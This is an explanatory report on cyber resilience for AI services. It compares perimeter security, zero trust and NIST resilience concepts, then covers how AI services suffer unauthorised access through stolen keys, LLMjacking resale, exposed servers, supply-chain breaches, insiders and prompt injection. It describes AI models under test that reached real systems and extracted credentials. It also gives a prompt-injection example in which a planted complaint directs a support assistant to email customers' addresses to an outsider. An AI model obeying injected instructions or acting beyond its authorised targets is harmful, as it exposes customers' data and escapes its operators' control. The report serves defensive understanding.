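# Cyber resilience for AI systems exposed to unauthorised access

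## What cyber resilience means and how it differs from perimeter security

Cyber resilience is the ability of a computer system and the people who run it to prepare for attacks, keep essential work going during an attack, recover, and adapt afterwards. It covers attacks that succeed, unlike much ordinary computer security, where the aim is to keep attackers out and a breach means the defence has failed. Much of the vocabulary comes from engineers who design systems for the US government, but the idea is not specific to governments or to AI.

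An AI service consists of a deployed model, the interface through which people and programs reach it, its credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove who is asking), its stored data, the tools it can operate and the machines that host it. Unauthorised access means that a person or program uses, reads, copies or alters any of these without permission. Defenders mostly agree on which techniques are available but disagree about what to protect first: the boundary, the inside of the system after an intruder gets in, or the service that customers depend on.

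### A support assistant and its five parts

A hypothetical online retailer answers its customers through an AI assistant, which is an ordinary design. An intruder could want something different from each part of the system.

- The model. The retailer rents it from a provider, which runs it on its own machines. An intruder might want free use of it, or a way to change the standing instructions that tell the assistant how to behave. One who got into the provider's machines could copy the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and then run it anywhere.
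- The interface. The retailer's website and internal software send questions to the model through an interface that accepts any caller with a valid key. Whoever holds a key can pose as the retailer, and the retailer pays the bill.
- The document store. The assistant searches it for return policies, product manuals and, since somebody once uploaded a whole shared folder, supplier prices. A competitor might like to read those. Writing to the store could be worth more than reading it, because a changed return policy changes what the assistant tells every customer.
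- The refund tool. Money.
- The saved conversations. These hold names, addresses, order histories and the occasional card number that a customer typed in unasked. They are useful for fraud, and an intruder who can delete them can also remove traces of the intrusion.

The parts of the system affect one another. An intruder who edits the return policy may not need the refund tool's credential if the assistant then issues refunds under the edited policy. Security engineers use the term "lateral movement" for an intruder's progress from the first system entered to others connected to it. The connections that make an assistant useful can also give an intruder many opportunities for lateral movement.

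### Perimeter security and zero trust

Perimeter security protects a network at its boundary. A firewall, which filters traffic between an internal network and the internet, keeps outsiders out, and the people and machines behind it are largely trusted. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that in government agencies, anyone who had logged in to the internal network could reach a broad range of the resources on it.

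That was a sensible use of effort at the time, even if it sounds careless now. If a company has one office, one server room and one line to the internet, security controls on that line can cover nearly all the traffic that matters. The tools of the time could apply only fairly static rules, and Rose and colleagues recount that US government agencies used them at a few large choke points because they had the most effect there. Early versions of the government's Trusted Internet Connections programme even required agencies to consolidate their outside connections and monitor them.

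The number of ways into a company's network then grew as staff worked from home and on their own phones, and as companies moved data to cloud services on other organisations' networks. Rose and colleagues argue that a typical organisation no longer has a single, easily identified perimeter. They also object that an attacker who gets past a perimeter can move on to other systems unhindered. They compare this to an airport, where everyone passes one checkpoint and is then trusted to wander around the departure area.

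The airport comparison fits the retailer's assistant badly even before anyone attacks it. The model runs on the provider's machines, the documents may sit with a different cloud company, and customers connect from everywhere. The key check at the interface is still a useful boundary of sorts. Rose and colleagues grant that perimeter firewalls help block attackers from the internet, but object that they do much less against an attack from inside and nothing for people and services outside the perimeter.

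Zero trust is an alternative to perimeter security that checks every request on its own merits, wherever in the network it comes from. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, was publicising the idea as "de-perimeterization" in 2004, before John Kindervag coined "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. In the NIST version, a policy enforcement point controls access to each resource. If an AI assistant's software tries to refund a customer $40, the enforcement point holds the request while a policy engine decides whether to allow it. The engine may consider the caller's identity, the state of the machine, the time of day and how the account normally behaves. A policy administrator then opens the connection to the refund tool or refuses it. Each permission covers one session and one resource, so permission to search documents does not allow the software to issue refunds.

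Zero trust already involves assumed breach, which means designing a system as if an attacker is inside or will get inside. Rose and colleagues want every machine to behave as though an attacker were on the same network, but they conclude from this that access decisions should be stricter and finer-grained. The focus is still on who can access what. NIST's 2025 practice guide keeps that focus, describing the purpose of zero trust as secure access for those with authorisation.

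So its limits are those of access control, and Rose and colleagues acknowledge them. Their principles do not directly apply to a service open to anonymous members of the public, because an organisation cannot control the state of strangers' devices. It can ask more of registered customers, such as a second proof of identity at login. This limit is a difficulty for a support assistant, which serves the public. Stolen credentials are another gap. Someone with a human-resources employee's credentials and work computer may still be able to read the employee database, because the employee is allowed to read it. The thief is restricted to that account's permissions, and a policy engine that tracks the account's usual activity may detect something odd, so this is still an improvement on a bare perimeter. But these protections help little if the stolen credential is for the refund tool, because the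 thief may then be able to issue refunds.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose et al., 2020) warns that an attacker might trick a software agent that manages network security into doing something the attacker has no right to do. It also warns that such agents may face weaker identity checks than people do, perhaps needing a single key where a person would need two proofs of identity. A support assistant with a refund tool can be tricked in the same way. If a customer talks it into an improper refund, every check can still pass, because the assistant is what it appears to be and is allowed to use the tool.

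### Four verbs and a premise

The standard definition of cyber resilience comes from *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), published as NIST Special Publication 800-160, Volume 2, Revision 1. It defines "cyber resiliency", NIST's term, as the ability to "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to adverse conditions, stresses ...". Cyber resources are roughly anything that handles electronic information and is reachable over a network. Many organisations use "cyber resilience" more loosely, to mean mostly good security habits and plans for staying in business. Ross and colleagues complain that this usage generally leaves out how engineers design the system.

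Each verb stands for a group of strategies, and a longer catalogue of objectives and techniques hangs beneath them.

Anticipating attacks means deterring, avoiding or preventing them, as well as planning for them and rehearsing the plan. Resilience therefore includes prevention, which people who contrast it with perimeter security tend to forget. The retailer anticipates attacks when it issues keys that expire quickly, records who may switch off the refund tool overnight, and has that person practise doing it. Replacing keys on a schedule would count as what Ross and colleagues call morphing, in which the system keeps changing so that what an attacker has learned becomes less useful over time.

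A system withstands an attack by continuing to work while the damage is happening, "even when those threats are not detected". For example, a daily ceiling on refunds limits the loss from an intruder nobody has noticed. The system can also shift an attack onto another component, or discard a damaged part and work without it. If the document store looks suspect, the retailer can disconnect it and have the assistant pass policy questions to staff. Ross and colleagues are willing to sacrifice less critical parts to contain an attack.

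Recovery might mean returning to a known-good state, which is an earlier state that the operator has grounds to believe is untampered. It might also mean rebuilding the essential functions from whatever remains, or replacing suspect components with new ones. The retailer could restore last month's copy of the document store and issue new keys. Ross and colleagues note that a system can apply these strategies whether or not anyone has detected an attack. For example, a retailer that rebuilds the document store from approved originals every night would remove some tampering that it never knew about.

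Adapting means correcting the weakness, reducing the number of ways into the system, or preparing for future threats. Sometimes this leads to a redesign. After an incident, for example, the retailer might limit the assistant to proposing refunds and have a separate program with fixed rules pay them.

Ross and colleagues start from the assumption that an adversary will breach the defences and establish a long-term presence. This adversary is the "advanced persistent threat", an attacker with the skill and resources to keep trying by several routes, adjust to the defence and stay hidden. It can be a state or anyone else with those traits. They argue that modern systems are so large and complicated that such an attacker will always find a weakness, such as unpatched software, a bad setting, an employee who believes a false story or a compromised supplier. The intruder may then go unnoticed for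 months or years, or forever, and a defender who removes one can rarely be certain that it is gone.

This is an assumption for designers to work from, and it is stronger than the evidence Ross and colleagues give for it. They refer to numerous reports of long intrusions but give no rates, which is not enough to support the word "always". A defence ministry should probably accept the premise anyway. An online retailer could reasonably question whether such a patient attacker would want access to its refund tool. Ross and colleagues also say that the degree of resilience should match how critical the system is, so the retailer doesn't need to build to a ministry's standard. But they add that the methods of advanced attackers can become commodity tools for less skilled ones, so the retailer may face those methods even if advanced attackers never target it.

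### Security, reliability and fault tolerance

Resilience overlaps with several older engineering aims, which an appendix to the NIST text distinguishes. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that how far it differs from security depends on how security is defined. If security means freedom from conditions that cause unacceptable losses, resilience engineering is a speciality within it. Many practitioners use a narrower definition, which is keeping information confidential, intact and available. Resilience also covers harms that fit badly under those headings. Someone who runs their own jobs through the retailer's key at night has taken over a resource without disrupting anything, and perhaps without reading anything. If support staff stop trusting the assistant after an incident and quietly go back to answering by hand, the company works differently even if the assistant is now fine. Ross and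 colleagues also count changes in behaviour that spread trouble to outside systems, which for the retailer could mean its payment processor.

Reliability is the ability to function under stated conditions for a stated time. Those conditions do not usually include someone trying to break the system, and they cannot include an attack that nobody has thought of. An assistant that answers within two seconds throughout the holiday rush is reliable, but it may respond just as reliably to an intruder using a stolen key that still works.

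A fault-tolerant system keeps working correctly when some of its hardware or software fails. Suppose the retailer keeps a live copy of the document store in each of two data centres. If a disk fails in one, the other still has the documents. But if someone puts a false return policy in one copy, the replication that protects against disk failure will carry it to the other. Resilience engineering borrows techniques from fault tolerance, but Ross and colleagues add that an attacker can cause, imitate or exploit a fault, possibly without being detected.

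Cyber resilience also differs from older kinds of resilience engineering because it can't assume that an attack will be noticed. Engineers who study how systems survive storms or breakdowns usually assume that somebody will notice the disruption, but an intruder who copies conversations or creates a spare account may not disrupt anything. Ross and colleagues point out that the visible interruption may come only when defenders find the intruder and start removing suspect components. The retailer's customers could therefore lose access to the assistant just as its security is improving.

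### From intrusion tolerance to the NIST text

Researchers were trying to build systems that survive intruders well before anyone used the term "cyber resilience". Deswarte and Powell's *MAFTIA concepts* lists milestones including an intrusion-tolerant file system from 1985 and an intrusion-tolerant security server from 1991. Engineers already knew how to keep a machine running when a part broke, and this work treated an intrusion as another kind of fault. The full name of MAFTIA, Malicious- and Accidental-Fault Tolerance for Internet Applications, reflects this idea. The European project ran from 2000 to 2002 and took about 45 person-years.

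Americans working on the same problem used the term "survivability". Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute wrote in CMU/SEI (2000) that no amount of security can guarantee that intruders will stay out of a system. They wanted systems that fulfil their mission on time despite intrusions, failures or accidents. These systems would have to resist intrusions, recognise their effects and recover services afterwards.

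The present vocabulary took shape at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. Bodeau and Graubart's *Cyber Resiliency Engineering Framework* (2011) set out four goals: anticipate, withstand, recover and evolve. NIST built on that framework in *Developing Cyber Resilient Systems*, which it published in November 2019 and revised in December 2021. Bodeau and Graubart co-authored the NIST text, which changed "evolve" to "adapt". Detection had a smaller role in the revision than in the Carnegie Mellon report of 2000, where recognition was one of the three abilities. By 2021, Ross and colleagues were listing many techniques that do not depend on detecting the attacker.

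### The three approaches side by side

*Cyber Resiliency Against Supply Chain Attacks* (Laderman, 2018), a set of MITRE slides, compares conventional security with resilience in a table. Laderman says conventional defenders expect attackers who have limited ability, come and go, and do not hide well. Few security teams would recognise themselves in that description, and she is arguing for resilience. Her distinction about recovery is more convincing. Conventional defenders also plan for recovery, but they assume the attacker will have gone by then. Resilience requires them to recover while the attacker may still be present.

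| | Perimeter security | Zero trust | Cyber resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the attacker | Outside; defenders can keep an attacker out, or quickly find and remove one | Perhaps on the network already, so location proves nothing | Inside now or soon, well hidden, and likely to return |
| Object of protection | The internal network and whatever is on it | Each separate resource, such as a database or a tool | The work that the organisation needs the system to do |
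| Meaning of failure | An outsider gets in | Somebody reaches a resource without the right to it | Essential work stops, or nobody can rely on its results |
| After entry | Few obstacles to lateral movement | A new check at each resource, though a stolen account still opens whatever its owner could open | Essential work continues, perhaps at a reduced level, while defenders limit the spread and restore what they can |

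Few organisations rely on only one of these approaches. When NIST announced the draft revision by Ross and colleagues, it described the strategy as a reversal of perimeter defence, protecting systems "from the inside out instead of from the outside in". The draft itself is less radical. Ross and colleagues assume a foundation of ordinary security throughout, and they describe some resilience techniques, such as dividing a network into segments, as essential to zero trust. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run perimeters and zero trust together. Zero trust also needs resilience because nothing can connect to anything else if an attacker or a botched update disables the policy engine. They advise keeping copies of the engine in several places, and cite NIST's resilience guidance on how to do so.

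The dispute is over priority. Money is part of the reason, since a retailer with two security engineers has to choose what they work on. But the aims can also conflict. Detailed records help defenders spot an intruder, but Rose and colleagues warn that stored records of network traffic become a target themselves. The retailer's saved conversations are also both useful to defenders and a target for attackers. Ross and colleagues accept that a system may have to run for a while in an insecure state to keep an essential function going, which is close to the opposite of what someone focused on perimeter security would advise.

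Suppose the retailer learns, on its busiest weekend, that a stranger has held a valid key for a month. Someone who puts the boundary first would cancel every key and take the assistant offline until the retailer knew how the stranger got the key. Someone who designs for a breach would want that key to have opened very little, so that the retailer could cut off one part and keep the rest running. Someone who puts the service first would start by asking how long customers can go without refunds (a limit that some organisations set in advance and call an impact tolerance) and whether staff can work through the queue by hand until Monday.

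## How unauthorised access to AI services happens

Intruders reach AI services by six main routes. They can steal or find keys and accounts, use servers left open to the internet, exploit flaws in the software around the model, come in through a supplier or hosting firm, or already have access as insiders. They can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, in the hope that it follows them. When an intruder has a valid key, the risk depends on what the key gives access to and how the intruder got it.

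An intruder who gains access can run the model at someone else's expense, read data, copy the model weights, or alter the model, its data or its actions. A provider can refund the bill and a retailer can restore a return policy that the intruder changed, but nobody can undo the reading of conversations or the copying of weights.

Weights are usually the hardest to reach, because a key like the retailer's gives access only to the model's answers. To copy the weights, an intruder has to get into the storage that holds them, either at the provider or at a company that runs a model itself. Many companies do run their own models. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, from the Google-owned security firm Wiz, reports that 63% of cloud environments have self-hosted models.

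People can also imitate a model without its weights. In distillation, they ask a model a very large number of questions and train a "student" model on the answers. The student only approximates the original model's behaviour, unlike an exact copy made from the weights. TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts* describes one set of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. Google says this violates its terms, but the people who do it may have valid accounts.

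Published classifications divide the subject in other ways. Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University's *Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the UK government commissioned, sorts weaknesses by stage of a system's life, from design to maintenance. It mentions a shortage of real cases to study, which has since ended. The *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre suggests that public bodies use MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS arranges these by the attacker's aim, from getting in to causing damage. This suits a security team that has found one step of an attack and wants to know what may come next, but an operator checking for ways in needs a list of routes.

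### Stolen keys and accounts

In 2023, stealing API keys for AI models took almost no skill because developers kept publishing code that contained them. Dark Reading's *Cybercrooks Scrape OpenAI API Keys to Pirate GPT-4* (2023) describes a user called Discodtehe, who boasted of finding more than 1,000 working OpenAI keys on one code-sharing site and gave free access to a chat community of over 800 people. A security specialist who tried a similar search found keys in under two minutes.

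Stolen access to AI services was once given away but is now sold. Security firms call this LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) that thieves run on other people's accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers cases investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Some groups break in and others sell the access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a resale service called Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250.

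Google's researchers conclude from the price gap that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. The price gap alone would be weak evidence, but they also found someone supplying the service with stolen keys. That supplier made over 500,000 calls to models in less than eight hours and left the owner with nearly $1 million in charges. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, likewise argues that resale services it calls "transfer stations" could not make a profit by buying access at full price and selling it at a discount.

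Demand for stolen AI accounts seems to be growing. SecurityBrief reports that their average marketplace prices more than doubled during 2026. Some malware that steals browser passwords now also steals the settings files of coding assistants, which may contain keys in plain text.

A stolen model key may give access to little beyond the model. LLMjackers more often got in with a stolen cloud credential, according to Help Net Security, and that can give access to much more. One intruder searched a company's data tables for administrator passwords. Others created extra accounts so that they could return, including one account disguised as a tool for reducing bills. In several cases the intruder turned on AI services that had been off, so even a company that does not use AI can receive an enormous bill for it.

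Owners do not always know what an API key gives access to. Briefly's *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* describes some Google Cloud keys that developers had published because they only identified an account for billing. When someone enabled Gemini on the same project, the keys began to work for Gemini too, without warning. Researchers found 2,863 such keys on the public internet, and a thief could use one to read uploaded files and run up charges. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* describes leaked keys that might have given access to private data or model weights.

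Most victims notice unauthorised access from their bill. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that a thief ran up that amount in 48 hours at a small Mexican software firm that normally spent $180 a month on Gemini. Google's first reply suggested that the firm would have to pay. The number of requests is a less reliable sign than their cost, because the cost of a call varies widely. The calls made for Jet Night cost the victim roughly $2 each. Wiz watched thieves make about 2.5 million calls with two other stolen keys, and iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* puts the likely cost at more than $100,000, which could be as little as four cents a call.

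Earlier signs are easier to miss. One group tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger an alert. An operator might do better to watch for new keys, new accounts and AI services that nobody asked to have switched on.

### Servers left open to the internet

A model server is a program that runs a model and answers requests. If it has no login and is reachable from the internet, anyone who finds it can use the model on the owner's hardware. They may also be able to read stored requests, or copy the model's weights if the server gives access to the files. NCSC-IE lists exposed model interfaces and unprotected weights among the weaknesses that attract attackers to AI infrastructure. The owner might notice heavy machine use overnight or requests from unfamiliar addresses.

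In March 2026, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, was running AI agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks with little supervision) on a rented cloud machine (METR, 2026). An AI tool had written the dashboard that controlled the agents, and a flaw in its code silently disabled the login. An intruder found the dashboard, and METR suspects they did so by searching newly registered web addresses for names connected with AI. The intruder asked an agent for the key it used to access the model and got it, then added a login key to the machine to get back in later.

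Over three weeks, the intruder used about $600,000 worth of model access through a key with no spending limit. METR received no bill because the model's developer had provided the credits for free, and its staff were used to heavy traffic and strange error messages from their own experiments. They eventually realised that none of them was responsible for the extra usage.

Some open servers run gateways, which are programs that pass requests to several model providers and may store a key for each. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that when Wiz ran decoy AI servers for 90 days, attackers tried to extract credentials and mine cryptocurrency on them. Their targets included LiteLLM, a gateway that The Hacker News (2026) also mentions in a report on an attackers' playbook. The playbook covered default administrator passwords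 and unfinished installations that an outsider could take over, both of which operators can fix without any knowledge of AI.

### Flaws in the software around the model

A login does not protect a service if the software behind it has a flaw. In one LLMjacking case, the attacker used a flaw in LiteLLM to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials. The Hacker News describes a more basic problem in another gateway, Bifrost, whose management login was off by default. An outsider could make the gateway run commands and get the keys for every connected provider. Bifrost's makers have released a fix. An operator might spot this kind of intrusion when a gateway starts an unfamiliar program or an ordinary account suddenly has administrator rights.

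Code that processes uploads warrants the same suspicion. Suppose the retailer lets customers attach a photograph of a damaged parcel. A program has to open the file before the model can examine it. If that program has a flaw, a specially made file could make it run an intruder's commands. The intruder would then have the program's access, perhaps including the password to the document store. Repeated crashes would be one sign of such an attack, but a connection from the image program to an unknown address would be a stronger sign.

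Coding assistants have a similar weakness because they open other people's projects. OECD's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Claude Code Expose Developers to Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes now-fixed flaws in Claude Code that let settings files in a malicious project run commands on a developer's machine and steal keys.

Other flaws expose data without giving control of the system. METR publishes records of its tests through a public viewer, and in May 2026 a bug in the viewer made it possible to read unpublished results too. The database also held some sensitive records that METR had put there by mistake. A security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the service offline and paid a reward. Attackers had probed the same service that month, but METR found no evidence that they discovered the bug.

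### Suppliers and hosting firms

Companies that run applications for others often store their customers' keys. iTnews reports that an intruder broke into Railway, one such company, on 20 October 2026 through a previously unknown flaw in the system that builds customers' software. The intruder took a credential meant only for narrow tasks, but an internal system accepted it for much more, which let the intruder copy Railway's source code. Using the code, the intruder found a configuration error and from there reached a machine with a credential that could decrypt customers' stored settings.

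The intruder took settings from up to 1.85% of Railway's workspaces, or about 100,000, and searched for names that matched AI keys. Railway removed the intruder the next day. It estimates that thieves ran up $740,000 in charges on the keys. Amazon and Google began issuing refunds, OpenAI was considering claims one by one, and the gateway company OpenRouter enforced its no-refund policy. Railway promised to cover any charges the providers did not refund. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, also linked a breach of its systems to LLMjackers that autumn.

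A Railway customer could have lost its keys even if it had managed them perfectly. The first sign of the loss would have been an unexplained charge or an email from Railway.

The chain of suppliers can be longer. Trend Micro (2026) traces a breach at Vercel, another hosting company, to password-stealing malware in February 2026, about two months before anyone discovered the intrusion. The breach came through a tool from a smaller company, Context.ai. According to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice exposed 150M+ downloads, and 200K servers to complete takeover*, a Vercel employee had connected the tool to a work account and let it read everything in Google Drive. An intruder then obtained Context.ai's access tokens. Somebody later offered a Vercel database for sale at $2 million.

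Many supplier breaches do much less damage. OpenAI says an intruder who got into Mixpanel, which analysed web traffic for OpenAI, obtained limited data about some of OpenAI's customers but no chats, passwords or keys. Anaconda (2026) reports that a breach at Metabase, a data-analysis supplier, exposed tokens for the workplace chat service Slack. The tokens belonged to a small group of people who used Anaconda's Kilo Code assistant, and Anaconda cancelled the tokens.

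A compromised software component could let an intruder alter what customers receive. OpenAI reports in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* that the attack affected the keys it uses to sign its apps. Computers use these signatures to check that an app is genuine, so someone who stole the keys might be able to pass off altered software as OpenAI's. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had done so, but it re-signed and reissued all its apps.

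### The OpenCode Console breach

OpenCode is an open-source coding assistant that runs on the user's computer. OpenCode Console is a separate service for teams. It stores a team's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers, and attaches them to members' requests so that members never see them (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, 2026). This is a sensible precaution for each team because fewer people handle its keys, but it also puts many teams' keys in one place.

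On the night of 16 October 2026, an attacker got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. The company announced the breach the next day in an X post, which Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari* (2026) reproduces: "We had a security breach last night related to a large scale distillation attack". The company said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of them people who had linked outside providers. That morning they received an email titled "Action Required: Potential provider key breach", which warned that the breach might have exposed their saved keys.

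Some affected users already knew about the unauthorised access. One developer had received spending alerts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before going to bed. Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026) lists some of the losses users reported: $281 at OpenAI and $168 at Anthropic for one person, more than $700 at OpenAI for another, and $1,700 in total for a third.

Anthropic revoked the keys it believed the attacker had taken, and Google disabled keys and suspended projects that showed signs of misuse. OpenAI worked with OpenCode to restore access and refunded the credits used in the attack. OpenCode told users to cancel their keys with each provider, because deleting a key from Console would not stop a thief who had a copy. Safeguard, a software-security firm, also advised users to check that the provider rejected the old key, and warned that a key with no suspicious use might still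 have been stolen.

Dax Raad, a co-founder of OpenCode, said the attackers tried continuously for 48 hours to get into its systems, and that the team kept defensive AI agents running throughout. The commercial models the team used for the investigation refused to analyse the attackers' code because it set off their safety filters. OpenCode got round this by joining an OpenAI programme that gives verified defenders less restricted models. The company did not explain how the attackers first got in or how it had stored the keys.

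Its description of the breach as part of a distillation attack drew objections almost at once. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote that it was odd to call a theft of keys "distillation", and that he could not see why the volume was so high or how it related to training a model. Security specialists cited by Infobae thought it might be an ordinary breach whose purpose nobody had yet proved.

The theft and the charges at OpenCode are well documented, but the motive is still a guess. OpenCode's explanation, distillation, is plausible because distillation needs a great many answers, and stolen keys provide them at the victim's expense. But a busy resale service would also produce heavy traffic, including from people in countries where American companies restrict access. Both explanations could be true, because, as Unit 42 notes, somebody who wants to train a rival model can buy access from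 a transfer station. The content of the requests might settle the question, since someone collecting training material would probably send long runs of similar prompts, while a reseller's customers would ask about many different things. OpenCode's announcement gave no such evidence. Railway also suspects distillation in its own case but has not established whether its intruder ran the resale services involved.

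### Insiders

Insiders exceed their legitimate access or lend it to somebody else. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from general release because it feared what hackers could do with it. A private chat group reportedly began using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* says the group guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's usual naming pattern. An employee of one of Anthropic's contractors helped, using shared accounts and keys that belonged to authorised contractors.

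The group apparently attacked nobody. But although the release was restricted, thousands of people at about 40 partner companies had access, according to PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* (2026).

Insiders are hard to spot because their credentials are valid and much of their activity looks like normal work. Unusual hours or volumes of activity may be the only sign, and a shared account makes even those hard to trace to a person. Departing staff are also a problem. Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group told Dark Reading that about a fifth of technology staff change jobs each year, so a company that keeps keys in its code loses track of many of those keys even without a breach.

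Insiders can also pose a threat without meaning harm. NCSC-IE counts staff who use AI tools without approval as a possible insider threat. ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company’s entire Cursor budget in one sitting* describes a developer at OX Security who used up the firm's monthly budget for Cursor, a coding tool, within hours. The developer then found that an ordinary user could raise the company's spending limit to more than $1 million without the administrator being notified.

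### Prompt injection

A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's question and any documents it has looked up as one sequence of text. Developers train models to give some parts more authority than others, but this training sometimes fails. The model may therefore follow a sentence in a document if that sentence looks like an instruction.

An employee of the retailer might ask the assistant to summarise the day's complaints. One complaint, from an outsider, includes an instruction to look up other customers' addresses and email them to the outsider. The outsider cannot open the customer database, but the assistant can because it works with the employee's permissions. If it follows the instruction and can send email, the outsider receives the addresses.

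If unauthorised access means reading or altering something without permission, prompt injection can produce it. The outsider now has addresses that the retailer never gave them permission to read, even though nobody broke a login or stole a credential and the software did what its permissions allow. Under a narrower definition that requires getting past a security control, this would be misuse. Rose and colleagues had much the same concern about tricked security software. Unlike after the theft of a key, changing the credentials does nothing to prevent a repeat.

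The distinction between authorised and unauthorised access is less clear when the person typing is also the attacker. Google's researchers mention people who prompt customer-support chatbots to write code for them. These people are allowed to use the chatbot, but it isn't meant for that purpose, and the company pays for the answers. NCSC-IE defines prompt injection as manipulating inputs to change what a model does, which is broad enough to include this behaviour.

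Prompt injection can also cost money. In OX Security's demonstration against Cursor, one malicious link placed a prompt in a developer's chat and raised the team's spending limit, and another set off an endless series of requests. SentinelOne's *The convergence of cloud secrets and AI risk* describes attackers using prompt injection to extract data, and warns of misleading material placed in the documents a model consults. Such material can keep affecting answers until somebody removes it. Wiz recorded real attackers attempting prompt injection against its decoy AI agents.

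The login records may look normal, so the retailer would have to notice that the assistant had read records unrelated to the question or sent something to an address it had never used before.

### Which routes lead to which results

In the table, "happened" means an intruder did it in a reported incident, and "demonstrated" means researchers or staff showed it could work. "Possible" means it depends on what the particular key, machine or person can access.

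| Route | Using the model at another's expense | Reading data | Copying weights | Altering the model, its data or its actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys and accounts | Happened: Jet Night | Happened: searches of company data | Possible if the key opens private model storage | Happened: intruders switched on AI services |
| Open servers | Happened: METR | Possible | Possible if the server exposes the files | Happened: METR's intruder added a login key |
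| Software flaws | Possible through a gateway's keys | Possible: METR's viewer | Possible if the flaw gives control of the machine that stores them | Happened: a LiteLLM attacker gained administrator rights |
| Suppliers and hosting firms | Happened: OpenCode, Railway | Happened: Mixpanel | Possible if the supplier hosts the model | Possible: OpenAI's signing keys |
| Insiders | Happened: Mythos Preview | Possible | Possible for staff who can reach the files | Demonstrated: Cursor's spending limit |
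| Prompt injection | Demonstrated: Cursor | Possible | Unlikely, since few assistants can open their own weights | Demonstrated: Cursor |

In practice, one attack can fit more than one row. METR's intruder got in through an open server and took a key. Someone who steals a key to the retailer's document store could plant instructions there for the assistant to follow.

### Who the intruders are

Criminals seeking money account for most of the incidents with a known motive. Some also use AI in their attacks. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an intruder, probably seeking money, who set up a team of AI agents inside a victim's cloud account and stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. Railway believes its attacker used models whose safety restrictions had been removed.

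States have more patience and better funding, and may want secrets more than free computing, but they can use the computing as well. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) describes a suspected China-linked espionage group that ran AI models inside cloud environments it had breached. The group used its victims' computing power, and outsiders had less chance to monitor what it was doing. After the Mythos Preview leak, one security executive said that states almost certainly had the model already. The executive inferred this from how easily a group of hobbyists had got in, and offered no direct evidence.

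Security researchers look for the same weaknesses in order to report them, some with the operator's permission and some without. The operator may not be able to tell from its logs whether it is seeing a researcher or an attacker until the researcher emails a report. METR learned about the bug in its viewer from such an email.

AI agents can also break into systems without anyone intending it. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* discusses models that were supposed to attack fictional targets in a test but reached real systems. One of them extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The models got in through weak passwords, reused credentials and pages with no login, and Sophos argues that the controls that stop a human intruder would have stopped them too. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test also broke into the AI platform Hugging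 Face.

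## The case for keeping intruders out

Companies that prioritise keeping intruders out do so mainly because some losses are permanent. If a thief copies a year of saved conversations from a retailer's AI assistant, the retailer can replace every credential and get the assistant running again within the hour, but the thief will still have the conversations.

### Losses that recovery cannot undo

Model weights are the strongest example, because a copy of them is a working product. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. RAND also pointed out that a thief avoids the cost of training. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent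 or less for about 750 words.

A thief can also remove the safeguards. Microsoft and NVIDIA make this point about models whose developers publish the weights, in a joint paper described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Anyone who holds the weights can change the model's safety behaviour, and the original developer cannot control every copy. The same is true of a stolen model, whose developer never agreed to that risk.

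Leaked secrets can't be taken back, because removing the files only stops new people from reading them. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in late March 2026, security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files at public web addresses, including a draft post about an unreleased model.

Even encryption protects a stolen file only until somebody can break it, so a theft that looks harmless today may do harm later. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) describes a concern that foreign intelligence services are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later.

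### Expected loss in two invented cases

A simple formula captures the argument:

expected loss = p × (L + r × D)

Here p is the chance of a breach over a period such as a year, L is the irreversible loss, r is the harm per hour, and D is the number of hours until containment, meaning defenders have cut off the intruder's access and stopped its spread. Better prevention lowers p, and faster detection and response lower D.

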